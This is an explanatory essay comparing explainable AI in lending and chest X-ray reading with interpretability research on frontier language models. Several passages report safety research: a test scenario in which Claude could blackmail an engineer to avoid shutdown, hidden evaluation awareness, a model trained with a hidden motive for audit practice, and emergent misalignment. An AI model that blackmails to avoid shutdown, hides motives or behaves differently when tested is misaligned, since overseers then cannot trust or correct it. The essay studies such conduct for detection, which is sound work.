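# Does the record of explainable AI in credit and medicine predict what frontier model interpretability will change?

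## Explaining credit and medical models, and looking inside frontier models

Explainable AI research develops methods for showing people why an AI system produced a particular output. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the need for such explanations back to MYCIN, a 1970s medical AI system with its own explanation component. Over roughly the past decade, lenders and hospitals have used explainable AI methods on the models that score loan applicants and read medical images. More recently, the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have begun to study what happens inside them. They hope the findings will change how they train, monitor and release those models.

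Some models, such as a short decision tree or a formula with a handful of weights, need no separate explanation because a person can follow them from input to output. These are called glass-box models. Explanation methods are techniques for explaining why a more complicated model, once finished, gave a particular output. A common type is feature attribution, which scores how much each input counted for or against one output. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) distinguish both glass-box models and explanation methods from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the procedure a network has learned. Frontier interpretability is the study of a frontier model's internal activity to find out what the model represents and why it acts as it does.

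### A refused loan

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) examines a lender's refusal of one simulated applicant. The applicant has an account 90 or more days overdue and uses 53 percent of a $30,809 limit on revolving credit, the kind a credit card provides. The applicant's oldest account is 294 months old. The lender scores the application with a tabular model, whose inputs are named columns in a table. The model estimates the risk of default by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The lender refuses the riskiest 20 percent of applicants, including this one.

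An explanation method then ranks the inputs. It compares the applicant with 50 others who only just passed and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among six groups of columns. Shapley values come from game theory and average each group's effect over every order in which the groups could be swapped in. A positive number counts against the applicant.

| Group of columns | Compared with a broad sample of near-passing applicants | Compared with the most similar near-passing applicants |
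|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Age of credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent applications for credit | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Installment loans | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The units are log odds, and a gap of 1.76 means that the applicant's predicted odds of default are nearly six times those of the comparison group. Late payments account for more than the whole gap in the first column because other parts of the record count in the applicant's favour. The long credit history counts against the applicant there only because of an interaction that Sudjianto and Burakov deliberately built into the simulation. In the second column, every comparison applicant also has late payments, so revolving credit contributes most to the gap. The applicant and the model are the same in both columns. Sudjianto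 and Burakov chose this case because the switch is unusually large, but feature attributions always depend on the comparison, which somebody has to choose.

The applicant sees none of these numbers. A US lender must give a refused applicant a statement of reasons, called an adverse action notice, so somebody has to turn the numbers into a short list of "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines one US bank's proposal for doing this, which fixes the number of reasons in advance and picks the set with the highest average Shapley contribution. The paper is about faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour on the input being explained.

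Applicants receive only brief explanations. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, publishes sample notices on which a lender can tick reasons such as "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others". According to the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "Length of residence" as the reason without saying that the residence was too short.

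Inside the bank, the same method is used by model validators, who check whether a model works as intended, generally before the bank first uses it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says this checking needs "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get things changed. It lists interpretability measures as one possible way to check that a model's design is sound. Validators are less concerned with a single applicant than with the pattern across many. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, late payments make the largest contribution for 57 percent of refused applicants and revolving credit for 26 percent. A validator who found an implausible column near the top of such a list would have a reason to question the model.

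### A chest X-ray

Medical images consist of pixels rather than named columns like those in loan applications, so the explanation is usually a picture. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement at a hospital in Taiwan. Eighteen readers, from board-certified radiologists to radiographers with less than a year's experience, looked for pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space around the lung. They used Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial program that checks X-rays for ten common abnormalities.

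The program supplies a second copy of the X-ray with a heat map over the image, the suspicious areas marked and the type of abnormality labelled. It gives each finding a likelihood between 1 and 100 percent. The clinician looks at both copies and makes the judgement, which in the study meant rating the likelihood of pneumothorax on a five-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes".

One well-known method for computing a heat map, *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), applies to convolutional networks, image models whose layers detect visual patterns and record on small grids where each pattern occurs. The method takes the network's score for one finding, say pneumothorax, and computes how strongly that score responds to a small change in each cell of each grid. The average response over a grid becomes that grid's weight. The method then multiplies each grid by its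 weight, adds the grids together and sets any negative totals to zero. The result is a coarse map of perhaps 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over the X-ray and colours. The bright region shows which part of the image supported the finding, but not which feature of the tissue raised the score.

### An audit of a language model

A large language model such as Anthropic's Claude takes in text and produces text, and an audit checks such a model for faults. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes responded in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers traced the cause.

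A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them to numbers that it processes through a stack of layers. The list of numbers it computes at one layer for a given input is called an activation. Activations carry information about the text so far and about what the model is likely to write next. Nobody can read this information directly, but researchers have several tools for extracting it.

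A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one concept in a model's activations. They collect activations from texts with and without the concept, and the probe learns to tell them apart. It can detect only the concept the researchers chose.

Steering alters a model's activations instead of reading them. While the model runs, a researcher adds or subtracts a direction, a pattern of numbers associated with some concept, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering on a rhyming couplet that Claude was going to end with "rabbit". In about half of their attempts, Claude ended it with a different rhyme, most often "mouse" or "house".

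A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and rebuilds the activation from them. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one recognisable thing. A person or another model still has to identify that thing, often from the texts that activate the feature most strongly.

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which produces features, a natural language autoencoder produces sentences. It consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, on the theory that a text good enough to recover the activation must contain much of the information in it.

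In the language-switching case, the researchers ran a natural language autoencoder over a conversation that had ended in a Russian reply. The resulting texts repeatedly described the user's first language as really being Russian, even before the prompt reached its most obvious clue, the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They then examined five conversations, one each for Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and in all of them the texts referred to the coming language well before the model wrote anything in it. This suggested that the training data contained faulty examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. The researchers later found training data that fitted this description.

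The autoencoders in the study captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations, and the texts they produce sometimes mention details that aren't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the texts for themes that recur across many tokens and check their findings with other methods.

Audits also look for things that a model does not put into words, such as evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition, spoken or not, that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, describes a simulated scenario in which Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude did not do it, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion of a test. But the text that the autoencoder produced from Claude's activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed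 to manipulate me". When a model recognises a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would behave outside one.

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults, so researchers also practise with planted-fault tests, in which investigators look for a fault that others have deliberately put into a model. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive behind dozens of strange habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. The investigator, an AI agent, won by identifying the motive.

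### What counts as a changed decision

An explanation can be accurate and welcome without changing what people do. A decision counts as changed if the same people, given the same case and model output but no explanation, would have decided differently. For an audit, the comparison is with what the auditors would have decided without the internal finding but with everything else they knew.

The test is strict because it separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the model. Suppose a junior doctor overlooks a pneumothorax, sees that the program gives it a likelihood of 90 percent, and changes the diagnosis. The model changed that decision, but the heat map did so only if the doctor would have kept the first reading after seeing the percentage alone. Ho and colleagues had their readers work once without the program and once with all of its output, so their study measures the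 value of the assistance as a whole and cannot isolate the heat map's effect.

Timing also matters, because an adverse action notice arrives after the refusal and so cannot have changed it. The notice might still lead the applicant to dispute an error in the record and the lender to reconsider. The discovery of the faulty data in the language-switching audit would pass the test if Anthropic repaired the data as a result and would not otherwise have found the fault in time.

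An explanation that fails the test can still be useful. Martens and colleagues list five purposes of AI explanations: winning acceptance for a system, justifying individual decisions, revealing faulty reasoning so it can be corrected, improving the model, and helping people learn in the long term. An explanation that justifies a refusal to the person refused may fully serve its purpose even if the refusal stands.

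An explanation can also matter for some kinds of decision and not others. A decision about one person settles a single case, such as a loan application or a diagnosis. A development decision is about how to change the model, for example by repairing the training data, removing an input or retraining. A release decision settles whether a model goes into use, when, and under what restrictions. Banks make release decisions when a validator reports on a new credit model, hospitals when they consider buying X-ray software, and AI laboratories when they finish training a frontier model. A feature attribution that exposes a faulty data column may persuade developers to remove the column but do nothing for an applicant the lender has already turned down.

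### The question, and five differences between the settings

After about a decade of use, explanations of lending and medical models seem to have changed few decisions. Frontier interpretability is much younger, and its practitioners expect it to affect how laboratories train, monitor and release their models. How far the older record predicts what the newer work will change depends on how much weight to give five differences between the two fields.

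The first difference is model size. A credit model may have a few dozen named inputs, while a frontier model computes enormous numbers of unnamed activations. The people who make the decisions also differ. A clinician or loan officer usually cannot alter the model, but the researchers who study a frontier model often work for the company that trains it. A third difference is adversarial pressure, the possibility that someone, or the model itself, has a reason to defeat the explanation. The law also requires lenders to give reasons to refused applicants, whereas AI laboratories look inside their models largely by choice. Finally, the kind of fault sought ranges from a mistaken score for one applicant or patient to a hidden motive that may never show in a model's ordinary answers.

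## The case for expecting little: explanations have rarely changed decisions

The pessimistic view of frontier interpretability is based on experience with earlier explanation methods. Researchers have built many of them, but several popular ones turned out to be unreliable, and few seem to have changed what anyone did. If the tools for looking inside frontier models are the same kind of method, they will probably have a similar record.

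In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) group feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and mechanistic interpretability together as methods that people apply to a finished model, and separate all such methods from glass-box models. They write that, in practice, explanations are "often generated and discarded without guiding meaningful action".

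This criticism is directed mainly at methods that promise to be useful to somebody, and it largely spares research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding. That exception covers much academic work on neural networks, but not research that a laboratory hopes to use in deciding whether to retrain or release a model.

### What researchers publish and what users report

Moshkovitz and colleagues collected 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, and its answers agreed with their own in 88 percent of the 25 cases they checked by hand. By its answers, 77 percent of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11 percent included a user study and 11 percent formally defined what an explanation should achieve. Feature attribution made up 18 percent of the papers,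 while concept-based explanations, which include sparse autoencoders, made up 31 percent. The shortage of user studies therefore cannot be due to the older methods alone.

The review left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common. It also covers published research, which is only indirect evidence of what happens in a bank or a hospital.

The same team got closer to practice by surveying 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Debugging a model was a goal for 52.9 percent. Only three people (8.8 percent) had regulatory compliance as a goal, so the survey provides little evidence about lenders who must send adverse action notices. More respondents chose their method for ease of use (52.9 percent) than for the rigor of the research behind it (29.4 percent). Nearly a quarter either had not checked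 whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were, and 38.2 percent had trouble fitting explanations into their work.

Yet 26 of the same 34 respondents said the methods had helped, 15 of them significantly and 11 moderately. The sample is small, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. They also note that earlier research found practitioners praising explanations they had misunderstood. "Helped" is also a looser standard than a changed decision, since a developer who found a data error and one who only felt reassured could both have chosen that answer. Even so, the result is some evidence against the claim that explanations are usually discarded, because more than half of the respondents were debugging, and people debugging a model can usually change it.

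Moshkovitz and colleagues say the waste arises because most methods reveal something about a model without specifying who should act on it or what that person can change. In their example, a faithful heat map correctly marks a lesion on a mammogram. If the radiologist has already seen the lesion, the map doesn't change the decision, because it adds nothing about the patient's risk factors or what to do next.

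They also doubt that practice alone will separate good explanation methods from bad ones, the way it did in deep learning, where working systems came long before any theory of them. They argue that progress in deep learning was clear because predictions kept improving on shared benchmarks. Explainability has no comparable score, so a poor method can stay popular for years.

### Methods that failed when someone tested them

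Saliency maps, a family of heat maps that includes Grad-CAM, are the best-known example. They look persuasive because the bright region often falls on the object in the picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced a test that can be run without knowing the correct map. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so an explanation of what it has learned should change when the weights do. For example, if a model computes *w₁x₁ + w₂x₂*, its output changes at the rate *w₁* with the first input and *w₂* with the second. The pair (*w₁*, *w₂*) is therefore a simple explanation of the model's behaviour, and new weights give a new explanation.

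For real image networks, the team replaced the trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained a network on the same images with shuffled labels, which left it no connection between image and label to learn. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely depended on the model's weights or its training data. Plain Grad-CAM passed. A developer using either failed method could have seen a sensible map of a network that had learned nothing.

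*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later softened this verdict by showing that the result depends on the images. The experiments used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures guided backpropagation passed, because its maps picked out the object that mattered and looked clearly different from the maps of a random network. The original failure may therefore reflect the test images as well as the method. This is hardly better news for someone choosing a method, because the test used to judge explanations also needs checking.

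A saliency map can pass the randomisation test and still be too inaccurate for medicine. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating ten common abnormalities. All seven did consistently worse than the radiologists, as the trade journalist Erik Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'*. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, and that its maps were better when the model was more confident. This pattern is unhelpful because doctors most need a second opinion on small, ambiguous findings.

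Researchers kept using heat maps after these results. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covers 127 studies, of which 47 described some explanation method and 31 used Grad-CAM heat maps. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists were more accurate with heat maps, but they always read the same scans without the maps first.

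Google DeepMind had a similar disappointment with sparse autoencoders in March 2025, when it tested whether they could help detect harmful intent in what users typed. A detector built on sparse autoencoder features might have been both accurate and understandable, but it did worse than a simple baseline, a linear probe trained directly on the activations. DeepMind then made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite further studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at steering a model's behaviour.

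DeepMind's result is evidence against one method of looking inside a model, but less clearly against looking inside models in general. A linear probe also uses the model's activations. It detects only a single concept, but that was enough for a known danger such as harmful requests.

### The argument from the track record

Two months after DeepMind's announcement, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a general argument from such episodes in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They were replying in part to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who had written that an "MRI for AI" might arrive within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott say the returns on more than a decade of work and millions of dollars have been "roughly nonexistent".

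Hendrycks and Hiscott point to a series of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, including saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and feature visualisation. Feature visualisation, which dates from 2015, generates pictures that most strongly activate a single neuron in an image network. Some neurons seemed to respond to whiskers, for example, but many turned out to respond to several unrelated things. In 2021, researchers studying the language model BERT found that the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron shared an obvious theme, but the theme disappeared when they switched to another collection of text. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue on theoretical grounds that any summary short enough for a person to grasp must leave out the rare cases that matter most for safety. They conclude that funders and laboratories should put less into mechanistic interpretability and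 plan on the assumption that it will fail.

This argument infers from past methods to future ones, so it is only as strong as the resemblance between them. Each method on the list produced a claim about what a network had learned, and each claim weakened when someone tested it on new data or against a control. It is reasonable to expect the same problem with the next method that produces claims of this sort. The list provides less evidence about whether findings changed decisions, because it records whether they held up and seldom whether anybody acted on them.

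The argument is also narrower than its conclusion may suggest. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which interprets patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them. They report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. Hendrycks helped develop the approach, so he is not a neutral judge of it. It is also closely related to probes and steering, two of the main tools of frontier interpretability. Someone who accepts the whole essay should expect little from attempts to reverse-engineer a model neuron by neuron, but could still expect a good deal from reading and adjusting its activations.

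AI safety researchers were already voicing similar doubts in 2023. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* that safety researchers were repeating the older field's mistakes. He said they worked on toy problems, judged results by intuition and hand-picked examples, and sometimes rediscovered existing methods under new names. He wanted them to ask whether an engineer could use a tool to find and fix a fault in a real system. Moshkovitz and colleagues still cite him in 2026 as evidence that explanation methods have had little effect.

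In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie challenged the reasons for doing interpretability research by examining how understanding a model might make it safer. He thought the tools of the time could not catch a model that deceives its developers, and that interpretability was poorly suited to predicting what future systems will do. For many of the remaining purposes, he argued, researchers had more direct methods, such as testing how a model behaves.

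Both critiques predate most of the work that now attracts attention. Planted-fault tests have since partly met Casper's demand for practical trials, and the researchers who traced Claude's stray Russian replies to faulty training data are a real counterpart to his hypothetical engineer. Anthropic has also detected a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested, which bears on Segerie's doubts about deception, although detecting a suspicion is easier than exposing a deliberate lie. These cases show that internal findings are sometimes of practical use. But there are few of them, and the laboratory that developed the tools also chose which cases to publish, so a pessimist can accept them all and still expect useful findings to be rare.

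### Evidence from lending that points the other way

Lending offers a good reason to doubt that explanation methods generally fail, as the tests of heat maps might suggest. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) report a large set of experiments they ran at Stanford with FinRegLab, a US non-profit that tests financial technology. The team used credit bureau records on more than 600,000 people to build four models that predict who will default on a new credit card. Two were simple, a logistic regression and a small neural network with a few dozen inputs. The other two, boosted decision trees and a larger neural network, used 652 inputs.

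Seven companies that sell explanation tools took part in the research, which also included free, open-source tools. In one task, each tool had to identify the four inputs that contributed most to a model's refusal of each of 3,000 applicants. Most of the tools used Shapley values. Others used LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour for inputs close to one applicant's.

Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the team devised two checks. First, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named inputs. If those inputs drove the refusal, the model should refuse that applicant too. Second, they changed the four inputs, improving them where possible, and counted how many refusals became approvals. They ran the same checks on four random inputs.

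| How the tool chose the four inputs | Lookalikes approved, complex models | Refusals reversed, complex models | Lookalikes approved, logistic regression | Refusals reversed, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive Shapley values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

An accurate tool should score low on lookalikes and high on reversals. Tools that picked the inputs with the largest positive Shapley values, those that pushed hardest towards refusal, did far better than chance, even with 652 inputs to choose from. Tools that ranked Shapley values by size alone, ignoring whether they counted for or against the applicant, were less reliable. On the complex models, LIME was only a little better than guessing. A lender that picks its tool carefully can therefore find real reasons for a refusal, which is more than many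 critics of explanation methods suggest.

The results were much weaker in a second task, where the companies had to propose changes that would win a refused applicant approval within a year. For the logistic regression, they proposed eight changes per applicant on average, and these succeeded for 80 percent of applicants. For the large neural network, they proposed 137 on average, which succeeded for 27 percent of applicants, and 43 percent of the proposed changes were larger than any the team had observed in the data over a year. For roughly a third of refused applicants, the reasons a company gave and the changes it proposed shared no inputs, so even accurate reasons for a refusal often didn't show the applicant how to get the loan.

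Explanations also helped the lender only a little when it wanted to change the model. US fair lending law gives lenders a reason to look for a less discriminatory model if the current one puts a racial group at a disadvantage. Lenders usually identify the inputs that contribute most to the gap between groups, then drop or modify them. Some tools identified those inputs reliably, but when the team followed company recommendations to drop them from the complex models, accuracy fell and the gap hardly narrowed.

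Automated searches did much better. They generated many alternative models and looked for ones that were both accurate and fair, usually by making fairness part of the training goal. When the lender approved everyone with a predicted default risk below 20 percent, the original boosted-tree models approved about 56 percent of Black and Hispanic applicants and 78 percent of non-Hispanic white applicants. The fairest alternatives from three of these searches raised the approval rate for Black and Hispanic applicants by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, but also approved more people who would default. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) notes that the most powerful ways of improving fairness did not necessarily begin with an explanation of the model.

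In DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders too, a method aimed directly at the goal beat one that first produced a description for people to read. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), in a workshop paper also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, suggest that the traditional link between finding the cause of a disparity and fixing it may be weaker with machine learning models. They limit this claim to using the information mechanically, by deleting the inputs at the top of the list. An analyst who understood why an input mattered might have found a better remedy, but the experiments did not test this.

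No loan officer or applicant made a decision in these tests either. The data provider hid the names of some inputs, so the team could not turn the explanations into actual notices, and the models had not gone through the repeated reviews a bank would require. The experiments show that an explanation can be accurate, but that accuracy alone is not enough to improve outcomes.

The lending evidence hardest to reconcile with the pessimistic view comes from Blattner and Spiess, who report that many lenders have held back from machine learning, or adopted it only in restricted forms, because they were unsure whether they could explain the resulting models. The need for explanations can therefore affect which models a lender uses, even if no explanation ever reverses a refusal.

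### Whether the older record is too generous a guide

Some pessimists would go further and treat the record in credit and medicine as an upper limit on how much frontier model interpretability will change. A credit model has a fixed set of named inputs, and people can check a medical heat map against a body part they know well. A frontier model offers neither advantage. If explanations changed few decisions even with these advantages, the pessimists would expect explanations of frontier models to change even fewer.

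Hendrycks and Hiscott cite work on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of the model that handled one specific task. They succeeded, but those parts did less well when the researchers slightly changed the format of the questions, so other parts must also have been involved. If months of work on one task still leave the answer incomplete, a full account of a much larger model seems a long way off.

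The lending experiments only partly support this reasoning. LIME became less reliable as models grew more complex, and workable advice for applicants became much harder to find. But the best Shapley-based tools identified the reasons for a refusal at least as well on models with 652 inputs as on the logistic regression. Complexity reduced the usefulness of explanations more than their accuracy. Neither trend can safely be extended to frontier models, because 652 named inputs are very few compared with a frontier model's internal activity.

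The older record is an upper limit only if explanations failed to change decisions because models were difficult to explain. Moshkovitz and colleagues attribute much of the failure to recipients having no clear way to act on the explanations. A radiologist may have nothing to do differently even with a perfect heat map, while a rough clue may be enough for a developer to know exactly which data to inspect. If this was the main obstacle, explanations of harder models need not change fewer decisions. The claim that the older record is an upper limit therefore deserves less confidence than the simple expectation that most new methods will disappoint.

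The pessimistic view implies a prediction about each of the five differences between the settings. Greater model size should make internal findings less complete and less reliable, so more of them fail on new data. Giving the findings to people who can retrain the model should help less than one might hope, because those people can also pursue their goals directly with probes, behavioural tests and automated searches. Adversarial pressure should make the findings even less reliable, since some methods gave misleading answers without it. Without a legal requirement, laboratories should be free to drop interpretability work that isn't useful enough, much as DeepMind turned away from sparse autoencoders, whereas lenders must keep giving reasons whether or not the reasons change anything. As for the kind of fault, a simple classifier should usually suffice for dangers that researchers can name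 in advance, and findings about hidden motives should be so hard to verify that few laboratories will delay a release because of one.

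## The case for expecting more: frontier interpretability is a different activity

People who expect more of frontier interpretability consider it a different kind of work from producing heat maps and Shapley values. Those methods explain a single output, while research on a model's internals looks for the mechanisms behind many outputs, including future ones. Researchers can also test their findings by altering those mechanisms and observing the effects.

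### Explaining an output and explaining a system

Kästner and Crook (2024) make a philosophical version of this reply in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They describe most explainable AI research as a "divide-and-conquer strategy" in which researchers develop many methods, identify situations where somebody needs an explanation, and match a method to each. They grant that this has worked for narrow purposes. LIME, for example, has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better. But LIME does not show how a model's internal structure turns inputs into outputs, so it is a poor guide to how the model will treat an unfamiliar input.

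Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, an image model trained to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. Researchers found that they could fool it by sticking a written label on an object, so that it identified an apple labelled "phone" as a phone. A heat map could correctly mark the label as the important part of the picture, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on the label and ignored the fruit. When researchers studied the network itself, they found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. This finding made the mistake easy to explain and to predict for other labelled objects. Ordinary reliability testing had not led anyone to expect it, and Kästner and Crook point out that nobody can test every possible input. They ask what a similar weakness would mean in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

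Kästner and Crook therefore want researchers to study complex AI systems much as biologists study organisms, by breaking them into working parts, locating those parts and experimenting on them. The resulting "holistic" explanation would cover the model's entire functional structure, which goes beyond summarising its behaviour across many inputs. A bank's validators, for example, can already count which columns mattered most across all refused applicants, but this count doesn't show how the model combines those columns. Kästner and Crook expect holistic explanations to take much more time and labour, but to allow better predictions and more precise control.

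The CLIP case supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. The researchers explained the mistake by finding one kind of neuron, without explaining the whole network. Some of the benefits of studying a model's organisation may therefore be available long before anyone can explain the whole model.

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi offer a stricter definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They require a mechanistic explanation to be model-level, meaning that it concerns the trained network and not the wider system around it. It must also be causal, describing how one internal state brings about the next, and falsifiable, so that an experiment could prove it wrong. A list of Shapley values does not meet this definition, because it relates inputs to an output and skips the steps between them. A probe alone does not meet it either,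 because it shows that an activation carries information about a concept but not that the model uses that information. Much of frontier interpretability therefore fails to meet the definition, as the older methods do, until somebody intervenes in the model.

### What an intervention adds

The rhyming couplet that Claude was going to end with "rabbit" shows the difference. Its first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before Claude Opus 4.6 began the second line, the natural language autoencoder produced a text that repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. This could mean that the model had already settled on its rhyme. It could also mean very little, since carrots and rabbits often appear together and any record of the first line might suggest rabbits.

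To find out, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the text. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then used the half of the autoencoder that turns text back into activations to convert both the original and the edited version, and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = *ĥ*(edited) − *ĥ*(original)

The subtraction removes most of what the two versions have in common and leaves a direction that corresponds to the edit. The researchers added this direction to the model's real activation *h* at the line break, and nowhere else:

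*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of the activation, and α sets the length of the added vector relative to it. For example, if α is 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation.

A strong enough push changed the rhyme about half the time. One version compared the man's hunger to "a ferocious mouse", but some were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at a different layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may have been partly lost in the rebuilding.

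The experiment is good evidence that the model's state at the line break affects a word it writes much later. It is weaker evidence that the original text described an existing plan, because a strong push towards "mouse" might put a mouse into the poem regardless of any earlier plan. Still, the autoencoder's text could have failed this test, and a reader who only judged whether the text was plausible would have had no such check.

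OpenAI researchers have used interventions to search for the causes of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely. In work described on OpenAI's alignment blog, they compared a model's sparse autoencoder features before and after the harmful training and picked out the ones that had changed most. They then steered the model with each of these features and had another language model grade its answers. Steering measured how far each feature caused the bad behaviour, whereas the comparison alone would have produced a list of differences, many of which might have been irrelevant. Steering with every feature was impractical, so the researchers would have missed any cause that wasn't on the shortlist.

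Blattner and Spiess also used interventions to test causal claims about credit decisions, by changing the inputs that a tool had identified as reasons for a refusal. Frontier researchers can also intervene between the input and the output, which is new. This helps developers work out which part of the process went wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that a true causal finding will be useful.

### Amodei's case for urgency

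Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known public case for this research in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that developers do not understand how their own models work, and that many of the risks people fear from AI stem from this ignorance. A developer who cannot look inside a model has trouble ruling out that it has learned to deceive people or seek power. He hoped that laboratories would eventually scan a finished model for problems, much as a doctor scans a patient, then train it further to fix what they found and scan it again.

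Amodei described a race between interpretability and the models' growing abilities. He warned that the five to ten years he allowed for a reliable scan might be too long, because AI systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei urged other companies and academic researchers to devote more effort to interpretability, and he supported export controls on chips partly because they might give researchers more time.

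Urgency is a reason to do the research and may attract money and talented people, but it is not evidence that the research will succeed. People had good reasons to want explanations of credit and medical models too. Amodei's essay is more useful for its forecasts, which gave Anthropic's interpretability team a target that others can judge its progress against.

### Two laboratories change direction

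Since then, two of the leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they had been disappointed by their own and others' progress in ambitious reverse-engineering. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models reasoning at length and acting as agents in complicated environments.

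There are several obstacles to a full account of how a network works. Networks store more concepts than they have neurons, so one neuron often represents several concepts. Researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would untangle these concepts, but they leave an error in the reconstructed activations that shows no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may also compensate, which makes the disabled part look less important than it was. This affects the intervention tests that are supposed to set mechanistic work apart.

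The team also blamed its own way of measuring progress. During 2024 it judged sparse autoencoders mainly by how accurately they could rebuild activations from a small number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given score implied about the model. The researchers learned more when they tried to use the features. For example, they had expected a classifier built on understandable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. They now start from a "proxy task", a practical problem with a clear result, such as finding a hidden goal that others have trained into a model. They try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only when those fail.

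A proxy task partly addresses the criticism from Moshkovitz and colleagues, because it provides the measure of success they found missing and usually implies an action as well. But a proxy task can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only open admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a careless test and still miss a model that lies more skilfully.

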